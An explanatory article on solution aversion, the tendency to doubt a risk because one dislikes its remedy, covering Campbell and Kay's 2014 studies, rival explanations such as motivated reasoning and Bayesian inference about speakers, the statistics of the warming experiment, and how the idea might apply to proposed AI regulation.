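# Solution aversion: how a disliked remedy can lead people to deny a risk

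## What solution aversion is

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem exists, or that it is serious, because one dislikes the remedy associated with it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, of Duke University's business school, named it in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They wanted to explain why Republicans in the United States doubt climate science so much more than Democrats do. Earlier accounts had suggested that this doubt was motivated. Campbell and Kay proposed that the motive came less from the problem than from the policies people associate with it.

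In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit in the 21st century. Some also read a proposal to address the warming with a carbon tax or other limits on emissions, while others read one that relied on profitable green technology in a free market. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the proposal was regulation, compared with 55% when it was green technology. The proposal made no difference among Democrats.

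Campbell told Physics Today (*Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science*, 2014) that the term labels something the theory of motivated reasoning had already suggested. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. *Their Economy and Our Health* describes two habits through which it often works: people look for flaws in information that conflicts with their identity, values or earlier beliefs, and they seek out information that supports what they already think. A person who scrutinizes only unwelcome studies can sincerely arrive at a lopsided view. Skill with evidence does not seem to prevent this. *Reasoning about climate change* cites earlier work in which Americans with greater numerical ability split more sharply by party over climate change, though researchers do not all explain that result in the same way.

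Solution aversion is a response to an unwelcome remedy, and people can dislike a remedy for several reasons. Campbell told VICE News that the effect depends on a person's own ideology rather than party membership. Cost alone may be enough to cause it. Henriks writes in *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase* that right-leaning voters worry less about the impact of climate change when their private costs go up.

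People also exaggerate how severe a problem is when the remedy suits their politics, which Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) call solution attraction in *Solution spillover*. This makes a result like 22% against 55% harder to interpret, because regulation may have lowered belief or green technology may have raised it. Comparing the two remedies cannot show which happened, so a study also needs a group of people who read the forecast with no remedy.

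### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

People may oppose a climate law because they deny the risk. Researchers usually call this denial climate skepticism, which *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* defines as disbelief in the existence, human cause or seriousness of climate change. By this definition, someone who accepts that people are warming the planet is still a skeptic if they expect the warming to do little harm.

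Other opponents fully accept the risk but reject the remedy because they think it costs too much or takes away a freedom they value more than the protection it provides. Their position doesn't conflict with the science, and a cheaper law might win them over.

A person can also accept the risk and be willing to pay for a remedy, but doubt that it will work. For example, a voter may believe the warming forecast but expect that a national carbon tax would only move factories abroad. *Fighting Climate Change* (2022), an OECD working paper that draws on surveys of more than 40,000 people in twenty countries, lists the perceived effectiveness of climate policies as one of three factors on which public support depends.

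Solution aversion also differs from distrust of the person giving the warning. A listener with no opinion about the atmosphere may suspect that the speaker wanted the regulation first and found the emergency afterwards. According to Physics Today, the journalist Andrew Revkin complained in 2011 that campaigners and some climate scientists mixed the science with their preferred energy policies, sometimes in a single sentence. Distrust does lower belief in the risk, and this can be reasonable if the speaker has a record of exaggeration. That makes it the hardest of the four to tell apart from solution aversion, and it is one of several rival explanations for the experimental results.

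*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a study of eight countries, found that politicians' attitudes to climate policy were closely correlated with their beliefs about climate change. One would expect this correlation equally whether belief in the problem produces support for the policy or dislike of the policy produces disbelief in the problem.

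### What the cost of a remedy should change

A simple rule from decision theory helps to say what is wrong with solution aversion, if anything is. Suppose that a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a remedy with cost C would remove the whole loss. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. The remedy costs C whether or not the harm would have come. So it is worth adopting when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

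The ratio C / L is a threshold, the probability above which the remedy pays for itself.

Suppose L = 100 and p = 20%, so the expected loss is 20. If the remedy costs 10, the threshold is 10%. The probability is above that, so adopting the remedy saves 10 on average. If the remedy costs 40, the threshold is 40%, and adopting it would cost 20 more than it saves on average. A sensible person accepts the remedy at 10 and refuses it at 40, but estimates the danger at 20% in both cases, because the price of a remedy is not evidence about how likely the harm is.

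The cost C can include more than money. Free-market ideology is the belief that markets work best with little government intervention, and a person who holds it may count a new regulator as a cost in itself. That person might put C at 40 while a neighbor puts it at 10. They could then disagree about the law while agreeing about the risk, without either making a mistake in reasoning. The rule can also account for doubt about a remedy's effectiveness. If the remedy removes only a share e of the loss, the condition becomes p × e × L > C. With e = 25%, p must exceed 40% to justify even the remedy that costs 10, so at p = 20% it is no longer worth adopting.

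In solution aversion, p itself falls. Suppose someone starts at 20%, hears about the remedy that costs 40, dislikes it, and comes to think the probability is 5%. This does no harm in the current decision, because refusing was right at 20% too. But if the estimate stays at 5% and someone later offers a remedy that costs 10, for which the threshold is 10%, the person will turn down a good bargain. Whether lowered beliefs last beyond the remedy that provoked them is an empirical question, and it can't be settled by measuring beliefs in an experiment minutes after people read about a policy.

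In *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a medical analogy. A patient prescribed a year of grueling treatment might question the diagnosis and insist on a second opinion, but might just take a pill if the doctor said it would cure the same illness. Much of this is reasonable, because a second opinion is worth more when a wrong diagnosis would mean a year of misery than when it would mean taking a pill. Closer checking is compatible with the rule above, but the patient breaks that rule by deciding that the first doctor was probably mistaken before hearing from the second.

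A drastic remedy can also raise people's estimate of a risk, because when a careful institution imposes one, they may reasonably infer that it takes the problem seriously. Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025), in *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training*, found effects in both directions. Compulsory training signaled that discrimination was an important issue, but it also provoked reactance, or resentment at being told what to do. That resentment was associated with denying that social inequity is a problem.

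### How researchers test for it

A typical experiment randomly assigns people to read about the same problem with different remedies, such as regulation or technology, and then asks them about the problem. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers that chance cannot explain must come from what they read. But an overall difference is not enough to show solution aversion, because the text about regulation might be duller or less convincing and lower everyone's belief in the problem a little. Solution aversion predicts that belief falls specifically among people who dislike the remedy.

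Statisticians call this kind of pattern an interaction effect, which is a difference between groups in how much a treatment changes their answers. In the warming experiment, changing the remedy moved Republicans by 33 percentage points (55 minus 22) and Democrats by about zero, so the interaction effect is about 33 points.

Interaction effects are harder to estimate precisely than overall effects because the researcher has to split the sample into four cells (two parties, two remedies) and compare one difference with another. With cells of equal size, the margin of error around the interaction is twice the margin around the overall effect of the remedy, so it takes about four times as many participants to reach the same precision. A large interaction in a small study may be due in large part to chance. And because researchers don't assign party membership at random, the interaction shows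 that Republicans reacted differently, but not which of the many things that distinguish Republicans was responsible.

Chance findings are even more likely when researchers can choose which results to report. Suppose a remedy has no effect and a team measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering their study, which means recording their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. Readers can then check whether the published test is the planned one. Jin and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments, and in each the link between resentment and denial was stronger among conservatives than among liberals. A preregistered study can still use a poor question or too few people.

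Researchers measure belief in a risk in several ways. Some ask for an estimate, such as how far temperatures will rise. Others ask whether people agree with a statement, or how worried they are. Kafka and colleagues studied "issue salience", meaning how important or concerning people find an issue and how much priority they think it deserves. Salience is a less direct measure of p. A person who puts the probability at 20%, and knows of no remedy that costs less than 40, could rationally give the issue a low priority. A drop in priority is therefore weaker evidence of solution aversion, on the strict definition, than a drop in the estimated probability. The clearest test is to ask people how likely or how bad the harm would be if nobody acted. Otherwise, some will assume that the policy they have just read about goes ahead and works, and lower their estimate for that reason.

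People's survey answers can also differ from their beliefs. In expressive responding, people answer to show loyalty or to protest, rather than to report what they think. Others hide an opinion that they expect the interviewer to disapprove of. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* uses list experiments in Germany and the United States to address this second problem. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with. A random half get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without anyone having to admit to it. As the title suggests, direct questions may miss some skeptics.

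### Why the question arises for AI

Proposals to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence now require a great deal from government, and voters have begun to care about them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, policymakers and industry commentators tend to present regulation as a trade-off between the risks of AI and the risks of regulating it. In that trade-off, disliking the regulation doesn't change how likely the harm from AI seems. If solution aversion applies here, people who dislike federal regulators may also come to think AI is less dangerous, and the choice of remedy would then affect who believes the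 warnings.

Three remedies come up most below. One is licensing, a rule that a developer needs government permission to train or release certain AI systems. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it as a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Permission can also be required of the company as a whole. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, modeled on the oversight of national banks, would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress before doing business, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would regulate developers without licensing them, because they could go ahead unless a court intervened.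 The government could stop a model only in narrow cases of near-term danger, and only by asking a federal judge, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A pause is a temporary halt or an agreed slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would temporarily halt work on certain advanced models. It would also require government authorization to develop or distribute such models, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. Someone who says they dislike the bill could therefore be objecting to the pause, the licensing or the permanent ban, and researchers could not tell which from a survey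 that named only the bill.

State control means government ownership or direct command of advanced AI development, which goes well beyond hard bargaining by a powerful customer. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* recounts a dispute in which the US Department of War wanted looser limits on its use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and the department designated Claude a supply chain risk. This barred the department's contractors from using the models, though the extent of the ban was still unclear at the time. Anthropic remained a private company that decided for itself what to build, whereas under state control the government would decide.

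## Why disliking a remedy might lower belief in a risk

There are at least six possible explanations for why people report less belief in a risk after reading about a remedy they dislike. They may want to disbelieve because it protects their ideology, their standing in a group, or their confidence in the way society already works. Or they may have no such motive and instead be copying their party's leaders, giving an answer they don't believe, or drawing a reasonable conclusion about whoever is warning them. More than one of these can be true of the same person. The cause affects whether a better-liked remedy or a more trusted speaker would help.

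### What disbelief might protect

Campbell and Kay observe that a warning about a problem usually comes with a remedy, which the speaker proposes or the audience guesses. A listener who believes in free markets may then reason that if the climate is warming dangerously, the government will have to regulate the economy, which would be terrible. The listener can avoid that conclusion by denying the warming, and so looks harder for faults in the evidence. Campbell described the motive in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." For example, a carbon tax could arrive next year, while the worst of the warming may be decades away.

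If people deny a risk because its remedy conflicts with a particular value, those who hold that value should react similarly, whatever their party. VICE News reports that the effect in the warming experiment was greatest among people who believed most strongly in the free market. A sharper test would look at people whose ideology differs from their party's. A Democrat who favors free markets should react to regulation much as a like-minded Republican does, and a Republican who doesn't object to regulation should hardly react at all.

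In *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes identity-protective cognition, in which people credit or dismiss evidence to keep their views in line with those of others who matter to them. They have an incentive to do this because one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but it can change how friends and colleagues treat that person. On this account, conservatives take a call for regulation as a sign that the evidence is associated with the other side, and they give it less weight for that reason. Kahan doesn't think that many ordinary people define themselves by an ideology. In his view, researchers who ask about political outlook are using it as a proxy for people's ties to others who tend to share their values.

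If a committed free marketeer had only environmentalist friends, Campbell and Kay would expect talk of a carbon tax to make this person doubt global warming, while Kahan would expect the person to go along with the friends. Researchers could also present a carbon tax as a conservative cause. If conservatives came to see it that way, identity-protective cognition would no longer give them a reason to doubt the science, but anyone who still objected to the tax would have the motive that Campbell and Kay describe. The two accounts are compatible, and Kahan told VICE News that the Duke study was "a very solid piece of research", though he wanted researchers to find out which laboratory effects also occur in the field.

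Kahan has also argued that people who reason well are better at defending their group's position, so reasoning skill widens the political divide. *Bayesian or biased?* tested this by comparing people's beliefs after seeing new evidence with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, ended up closer to the unbiased reasoner's beliefs. The researchers found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. This counts against Kahan's claim about skill, but people could still be protecting their standing in a group, however well they reason.

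System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, offers a third motive. It holds that people tend to defend the social order they live under, sometimes even when it serves them badly. They depend on that order and can't easily leave it, so believing that it is fair and sound comforts them. A warning about climate change threatens that belief because it implies that ordinary industry, farming and driving do serious harm and that society will have to change. Doubting the warning lets people keep trusting the social order. In this account, the problem itself is threatening even before anyone proposes a remedy, and a sweeping remedy makes the threat more vivid.

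System justification is difficult to distinguish from free-market ideology in the United States, where markets are a large part of the existing order. The two would be easier to separate in a country where the state has owned the electricity company for generations. Suppose the government there proposed to cut emissions by breaking up the company and letting private firms compete. A free marketeer would welcome the plan and would have no ideological reason to doubt the warming. Someone who mainly wanted to preserve familiar arrangements would find the plan alarming and, according to system justification theory, would be more inclined to doubt the warming.

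### Following leaders and answering for show

Most people have no time to study climate models or the design of a carbon tax, so many rely on elite cues, signals from party leaders and other public figures about what to believe or support. A voter who hears trusted politicians call global warming exaggerated and the tax a mistake may adopt both opinions. The voter then dislikes the remedy and disbelieves the risk, although neither opinion caused the other.

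Elite cues can therefore explain a correlation in a survey more easily than they can explain a difference between groups in an experiment. If researchers randomly assign people to read about regulation or technology, and no leader's position changes, copying leaders should not by itself make the groups' beliefs differ. The text about regulation might still remind Republicans of what their leaders say about climate change. Researchers could test this by telling everyone where the leaders stand on the science before presenting any remedy. If cues are the whole explanation, people's beliefs should then be the same whichever remedy they read about.

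Party cues can be powerful. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) showed 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. An endorsement from politicians in their own party had more than twice as much influence on how people said they would vote as a reason in the proposition's favor. This could be loyalty, but people may also think their party's politicians tend to back good policies.

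Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the idea that people use party cues as a shortcut. In two large experiments, information about a policy weakened the influence of the cues, while effortful thinking by itself did not. This is consistent with people using cues to fill gaps in their knowledge. However, the experiments were about opinions on policies, and information about a risk may not weaken the influence of cues about that risk in the same way.

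Expressive responding is an even simpler explanation. A Republican who has just read about a carbon tax may treat a question about the seriousness of warming as a question about the tax, and answer "not serious" to express opposition to it. If that explains the result, paying people for correct answers should shrink the effect, because answering in protest would then cost them money.

Paying people for correct answers works only if researchers can check the answers, and they can't check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay anyone. They could instead pay for correct guesses about last year's average global temperature, or about what a particular scientific report predicts. But someone can know what a report predicts and still think it is wrong. Choices with real consequences may reveal more about what people believe. If people who call the risk of flooding exaggerated still avoid houses near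 the shore, their survey answers probably didn't reflect their beliefs well.

### What a remedy can reveal about the speaker

A listener can also learn something from a remedy about the person giving the warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a risk is real, and has no preference about the answer. A neutral speaker would give a warning 80% of the time if the risk is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. In 100 such cases, the speaker would warn in 40 of the 50 where the risk is real and in 10 of the 50 where it isn't. Of these 50 warnings, 40 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise their belief to 80%.

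Now suppose the listener thinks that the speaker wants the remedy anyway and would often find a reason to call for it. This speaker warns with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it isn't. In 100 cases there are 40 correct warnings and 30 false ones, so a warning should raise belief to about 57% (40 out of 70).

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to write in odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

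odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if real) / P(warning if not real).

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much weight the evidence deserves. It is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for the neutral speaker and 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, for the speaker who wants the remedy. It would take five independent warnings from speakers who want the remedy to move a listener as far as one neutral warning. A warning from someone who would hate the remedy can be stronger evidence than either. If a free-market campaigner would warn with probability 0.4 when the risk is real and 0.04 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and belief should rise from 50% to 91%.

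Two listeners who both reason correctly can therefore start at 50%, hear the same words and finish at 80% and 57%, because one trusts the speaker and the other suspects an ulterior motive. If a call for regulation makes Republicans suspicious in this way and a call for green technology doesn't, they will believe the forecast less when it comes with regulation, as happened in the warming experiment. Democrats who see nothing suspicious in either proposal will respond to both in the same way.

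This explanation fits that experiment less well than it first appears to. According to VICE News, the statement about warming came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, whichever remedy people read about. For the explanation to hold, the remedy would have had to change readers' view of the panel or of whoever chose the text. That is possible, but a researcher could make it less likely by telling readers that the forecaster had no part in the proposal. If rational inference explains the effect, the effect should then largely disappear.

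Distrust of this kind can't make a warning lower belief as long as the speaker is at least slightly more likely to warn when the risk is real, because the likelihood ratio is then above 1. In the example, the most suspicious listener stays at 50%. Suppose a study finds an average estimate of 50% among people who read neither the forecast nor a remedy, and 40% among people who read the forecast with a disliked remedy. Suspicion of the speaker's motives would not be enough to explain the lower estimate. The second group might still have a reason that doesn't depend on what they wish were true, such as an inference that a speaker with better evidence would have presented it.

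### Why experiments struggle to separate motive from inference

Kahan defines motivated reasoning in terms of the likelihood ratio, the weight a person gives a piece of evidence. People who want accurate beliefs should decide that weight independently of what they already think and whose side the evidence helps. In confirmation bias, the weight depends on a person's existing belief, while in politically motivated reasoning it depends on their political outlook. The two usually look the same, since a loyal conservative tends to hold conservative beliefs already. They can be told apart on a new issue about which people have no beliefs yet, where only political motives would make the two parties weigh the same evidence differently from the start.

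He considers many studies of the subject invalid. Partisans who hear contrary evidence and don't change their minds aren't necessarily biased, though some researchers treat this as a sign of bias. Someone who is 95% sure of a claim, which is odds of 19 to 1, and gives full weight to contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should, by Bayes' rule, lower the odds to 4.75 to 1. That is still about 83% confidence in the claim. Others may have already heard the evidence many times and have nothing left to learn from it. It is also invalid to compare how much liberals change their views when shown a study on nuclear power with how much conservatives change theirs when shown one on the climate, because one study may be more convincing than the other.

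Kahan prefers tests that give everyone the same evidence and change only its political meaning. In one of his experiments, people watched a film of a protest and judged whether the protesters had been violent. Viewers with opposing outlooks disagreed about what the film showed, depending on the protesters' cause. Because everyone saw the same film, he attributes the disagreement to the viewers' stake in the answer.

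Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that changing the political meaning of evidence changes other things too. They examine two common designs, in which researchers either describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, or attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly source. Such an experiment can identify the effect of a motive only if the change affects people's reasoning through that motive alone, a condition statisticians call excludability. This condition fails if people also have different expectations about the two versions. For example, someone who already believes that one movement is more violent will interpret an ambiguous shove in the film accordingly, even if they care only about the truth.

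An experimenter could easily mistake the effect of a reader's prior beliefs for motivated reasoning. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a claim is true and picks up a study that has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it reaches the right conclusion, and a 50% chance of being worthless, in which case its conclusion is random, with equal odds of supporting or contradicting the claim. If the study supports the claim, the reader should put the chance that it is sound at 64%. If it contradicts the claim, the reader should put that chance at only 17%. The reader would therefore judge a supporting study nearly four times as likely to be sound as a contradicting one, even if the methods were identical and the reader had no preference about whether the claim was true.

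Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reach a similar conclusion about research on climate opinion. Republicans and Democrats could respond differently to the same information because they want different conclusions, or because they all want the truth but trust different evidence. Most of the findings fit either explanation, so the paper leaves open how common motivated reasoning is.

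Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, formalized the problem mathematically in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. He showed that for any person whose wishes distort their beliefs, there is a hypothetical person who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and ends up with the same beliefs whatever evidence arrives. The listener at 57%, for example, might have sincerely judged the speaker to be biased, or might have thought the speaker neutral but discounted the warning because they hated the remedy. Researchers therefore can't detect motives merely by comparing how different partisans respond to information. But the result doesn't support skeptics of motivated reasoning either, because the existence of an explanation without motives is no evidence that it is correct.

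People's judgment of the speaker may also be motivated. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models people who want to reach a conclusion and adjust other beliefs to make it plausible. A supporter of a failing politician, for instance, may decide that the newspapers reporting the failure are biased. Similarly, a person who dislikes carbon taxes might persuade themselves that climate scientists are political activists, which would make it logical to discount their warnings. Asking people whether they trust the speaker will not show whether distrust caused their disbelief or is an excuse for it.

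### Tests that could tell them apart

Some newer experiments avoid the problem by using evidence for which the correct response is known. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people factual questions with numerical answers and found the number each person thought equally likely to be too high or too low. He then gave them a message saying either that the real answer was higher than that number or that it was lower, from a source that might or might not be truthful. Because each person considered the two possibilities equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about whether the source was honest, and an unbiased person should trust good news and bad news equally.

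People trusted messages more when they suited their politics. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler reports evidence of politically motivated reasoning on seven topics, including climate change, crime and gun laws. Because the message carries no information about the source, differences in prior beliefs can't explain the result. The design also rules out some ordinary errors, such as a general tendency to favor what one already thinks, but it relies on people being able to state their midpoint accurately.

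The experiment shows that political motives can affect reasoning about the climate, but it did not vary the remedy. A researcher could adapt it by asking people for their midpoint on future warming, randomly assigning them to read about a carbon tax or green technology, and asking for the midpoint again. Participants would then receive a message that warming will be greater than their second midpoint. If people who dislike the tax trust the message less after reading about the tax than similar people do after reading about green technology, their expectations about the climate can't explain the difference.

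Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with more realistic information, so they based it on the order in which people receive that information. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't affect the final belief. A listener who hears the warning first, and assumes the speaker is neutral, goes from 50% to 80%, then drops to 57% on learning that the speaker always wanted the remedy. A listener who learns about the speaker first goes straight from 50% to 57% on hearing the warning. But a motive to deny the risk can make the order matter. Someone who already knows that a warning leads to a hated remedy may skim the evidence or forget its strongest parts, whereas someone who learns about the remedy afterwards has already taken in the evidence.

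In their first study, Little and Nunnari varied whether people saw the party endorsements before or after a reason for or against each proposition. People rated reasons that agreed with their earlier opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, which other researchers might have interpreted as bias. But endorsements had no more influence when people saw them first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. The study was limited to propositions with support in both parties, so people may have had little to defend. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports experiments on a more bitter dispute, over President Obama's health care law, in which people's resistance to evidence depended on how hostile the setting was.

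Their second study removed the party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side after reading the information, those who argued in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may do more than partisanship to produce motivated reasoning, and suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. They acknowledge that an order effect can have other causes, such as how memory works, and that their method would miss a motive that shaped people's beliefs before the study.

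The same test could be used to study solution aversion. Everyone would read the same evidence about a risk and the same proposal for a regulation, but half would read the proposal first. If people who dislike regulation believe in the risk less only when the proposal comes first, an inference about the speaker would be a hard way to explain the difference, because both groups finish with the same information. The predictions below all concern someone who dislikes a proposed regulation and reports less belief in the risk after reading the proposal.

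| Explanation | Why reported belief falls | Prediction that could tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to personal ideology | Doubting the risk avoids a conclusion that conflicts with the person's values | The fall follows free-market ideology within each party, even among people whose friends support the regulation |
| Identity-protective cognition | Accepting the evidence would put the person out of step with their group | The fall disappears if the person's own group adopts the regulation as its cause |
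| System justification | The risk implies that existing arrangements are harmful and must change | Belief also falls when a free-market remedy would overturn familiar arrangements |
| Elite cues | The person copies party leaders on both the risk and the remedy | Once people know their leaders' position on the risk, changing the remedy has no effect |
| Expressive responding | The answer is a protest against the regulation, and the belief stays the same | The fall shrinks when people are paid for accurate answers |
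| Rational inference about the source | The regulation suggests that the speaker would have given the warning anyway | The fall disappears if the forecaster clearly has no interest in the regulation, and a warning never leaves belief lower than it was before |

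## The four studies that introduced the idea

Campbell and Kay published the four studies in one paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in November 2014. One was a survey in which everyone answered the same questions. The other three were experiments in which people read about different remedies for global warming, air pollution or violent home break-ins. The warming experiment drew most of the attention, although its best-known percentages come from only 40 people.

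### The party gap and the expected cost of remedies

In Study 1, 189 people said whether they accepted a scientific estimate of future warming. They also rated how likely it was that humans were causing climate change, how remedies for it would affect the economy, and how much they agreed with free-market ideas. About 60% of Republicans accepted the estimate (consistent with 57 of 95), compared with 81% of Democrats (consistent with 76 of 94). The 21-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 34 points, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. There is little doubt that the parties differed, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

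The blog post *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) reproduces the averages for the other questions. They are easiest to compare in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. Republicans were about 1.2 standard deviations less inclined than Democrats to think humans were causing climate change, and about one standard deviation more favorable to free markets. They also expected remedies to be worse for the economy, but only by about half a standard deviation.

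Campbell and Kay used mediation analysis to test whether expected economic harm could explain the gap in belief between the parties. This method compares the overall gap with the gap among people who expect the same amount of harm. If the second gap is smaller, expected harm statistically "accounts for" the difference between the two gaps. In Study 1, expected harm accounted for some of the overall gap.

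The difference in expected harm can't have accounted for most of the gap in belief between the parties. Even if expected harm and disbelief were perfectly correlated within each party, a difference of half a standard deviation in expected harm would correspond to the same difference in belief, about 44% of the 1.2 standard deviations that separated the parties. Attitudes measured in a survey never match that closely. With a more realistic correlation of 0.45, the share would be about 20%.

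Expected harm may not cause even that share of the gap. Suppose people form their beliefs about the science first, and each standard deviation of disbelief raises expected harm by 0.45 standard deviations, because someone who thinks the problem is imaginary sees no benefit to offset the remedy's harm. The party gap of 1.2 standard deviations in belief would then produce a gap of 0.54 in expected harm, about what Study 1 found. A mediation analysis would still attribute a fifth of the belief gap to expected harm, even though expected harm caused none of it in this example.

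The same thing happens if something else, such as elite cues, causes both answers. A single survey can't rule this out, whatever statistical method the researcher uses, so the argument that remedies change beliefs must rest on the experiments.

### The warming experiment

Study 2, described earlier, paired a warming forecast with either regulation or green technology and included 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans. Everyone read the same statement, in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also attributed changes in the climate to humans.

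Campbell and Kay reported how many of the Republicans expected temperatures to rise by at least 3.2 degrees, how many thought climate change was real and caused by humans, and how many thought it was real, caused by humans and fixable. The published percentages are all consistent with groups of 22 Republicans who read about green technology and 18 who read about regulation. The table gives the number of people each percentage implies, with approximate confidence intervals.

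| What Republicans believed | Green technology (22 people) | Regulation (18 people) | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures will rise by at least 3.2 degrees | 12 (55%) | 4 (22%) | 32 | 4 to 61 |
| Climate change is real and human-caused | 15 (68%) | 6 (33%) | 35 | 6 to 64 |
| Climate change is real, human-caused and fixable | 14 (64%) | 3 (17%) | 47 | 21 to 73 |

One can check the group sizes against the test that Campbell and Kay reported for the belief that climate change is real and human-caused. Of the 40 Republicans, 21 held this belief. If the remedy had made no difference, one would expect about 11.55 of them in the green technology group and 9.45 in the regulation group, where the real numbers were 15 and 6. A chi-square statistic adds up such discrepancies over all four combinations of remedy and answer:

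χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 1.03 + 1.14 + 1.26 + 1.39 = 4.8

The paper reports a chi-square of 4.8. If the remedy had no effect, a value at least that large would turn up about 3% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold psychologists conventionally use for statistical significance.

The interval for the same belief comes from the standard error of the difference between two percentages:

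√(0.68 × 0.32 / 22 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 18) ≈ 0.149

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 29 points on either side of 35. The data are therefore compatible with regulation having reduced belief in the warning by anywhere from about 6 to 64 points, and few people would have found a 6-point effect worth reporting.

The finding is more fragile than a 3% false-positive rate suggests. If one more of the 18 Republicans in the regulation group had accepted human-caused warming, the same test would have given about 6%. The chi-square test is also an approximation, and its figure can be too low for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the 21 believers could have fallen into the two groups, gives about 5.5% for this belief and about the same for the temperature forecast. As evidence, 3% and 5.5% differ little, but both are close to the usual 5% cutoff.

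Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With groups of 22 and 18 people, a gap had to be about 30 points to count as significant. If the true gap were 15 points, the experiment would have had about a one in six chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been at least double the true gap. The 35-point estimate may be accurate, but a significant result from 40 people would have been about this large even if the true gap were much smaller. If the true gap is 35 points, another experiment of the same size would still reach significance only about six times in ten.

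Solution aversion predicts an interaction effect, so the Republicans' gap has to be compared with the Democrats'. In a column for the Bangor Daily News, Cass Sunstein reported that about 80% of Democrats agreed with the climate panel whichever remedy they read about. With about 40 Democrats in each group, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 17 points. If 80% of Democrats in both groups also believed that climate change is real and human-caused, the interaction effect would be 35 points, with an interval of about 1 to 69. That would support the prediction that Republicans reacted more than Democrats did, but it would give almost no information about how much more.

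Democrats may still be subject to the effect, even though their responses stayed steady. Few Democrats object ideologically to green technology, so most of them disliked neither proposed remedy.

### What the experiment compared

Study 2 had no group that read the forecast without a remedy, so the 35 points could reflect solution attraction as well as solution aversion. In Duke Today's *Going Viral With Research* (2014), published the same month as the paper, Campbell said he was studying the reverse of solution aversion, which he called "solution celebration". He suspected that people often exaggerate a problem when they identify with the expertise that might be needed to solve it. For example, an engineer proud of American technology might find warming more plausible after reading that this technology could fix it.

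Study 1 can roughly stand in for the missing group, because it assigned no one to read about a particular remedy. In that survey, 60% of Republicans accepted the science, which is close to the figures for Study 2's green technology group (55% or 68%, depending on the question) and far above those for its regulation group (22% or 33%). If the two samples are comparable, most of the gap came from regulation lowering belief, as Campbell and Kay supposed. But the two studies surveyed different people, their questions were not identical, and Study 1 asked about the economic effects of remedies, which may have brought regulation to mind anyway. The comparison therefore supports solution aversion but does not establish it.

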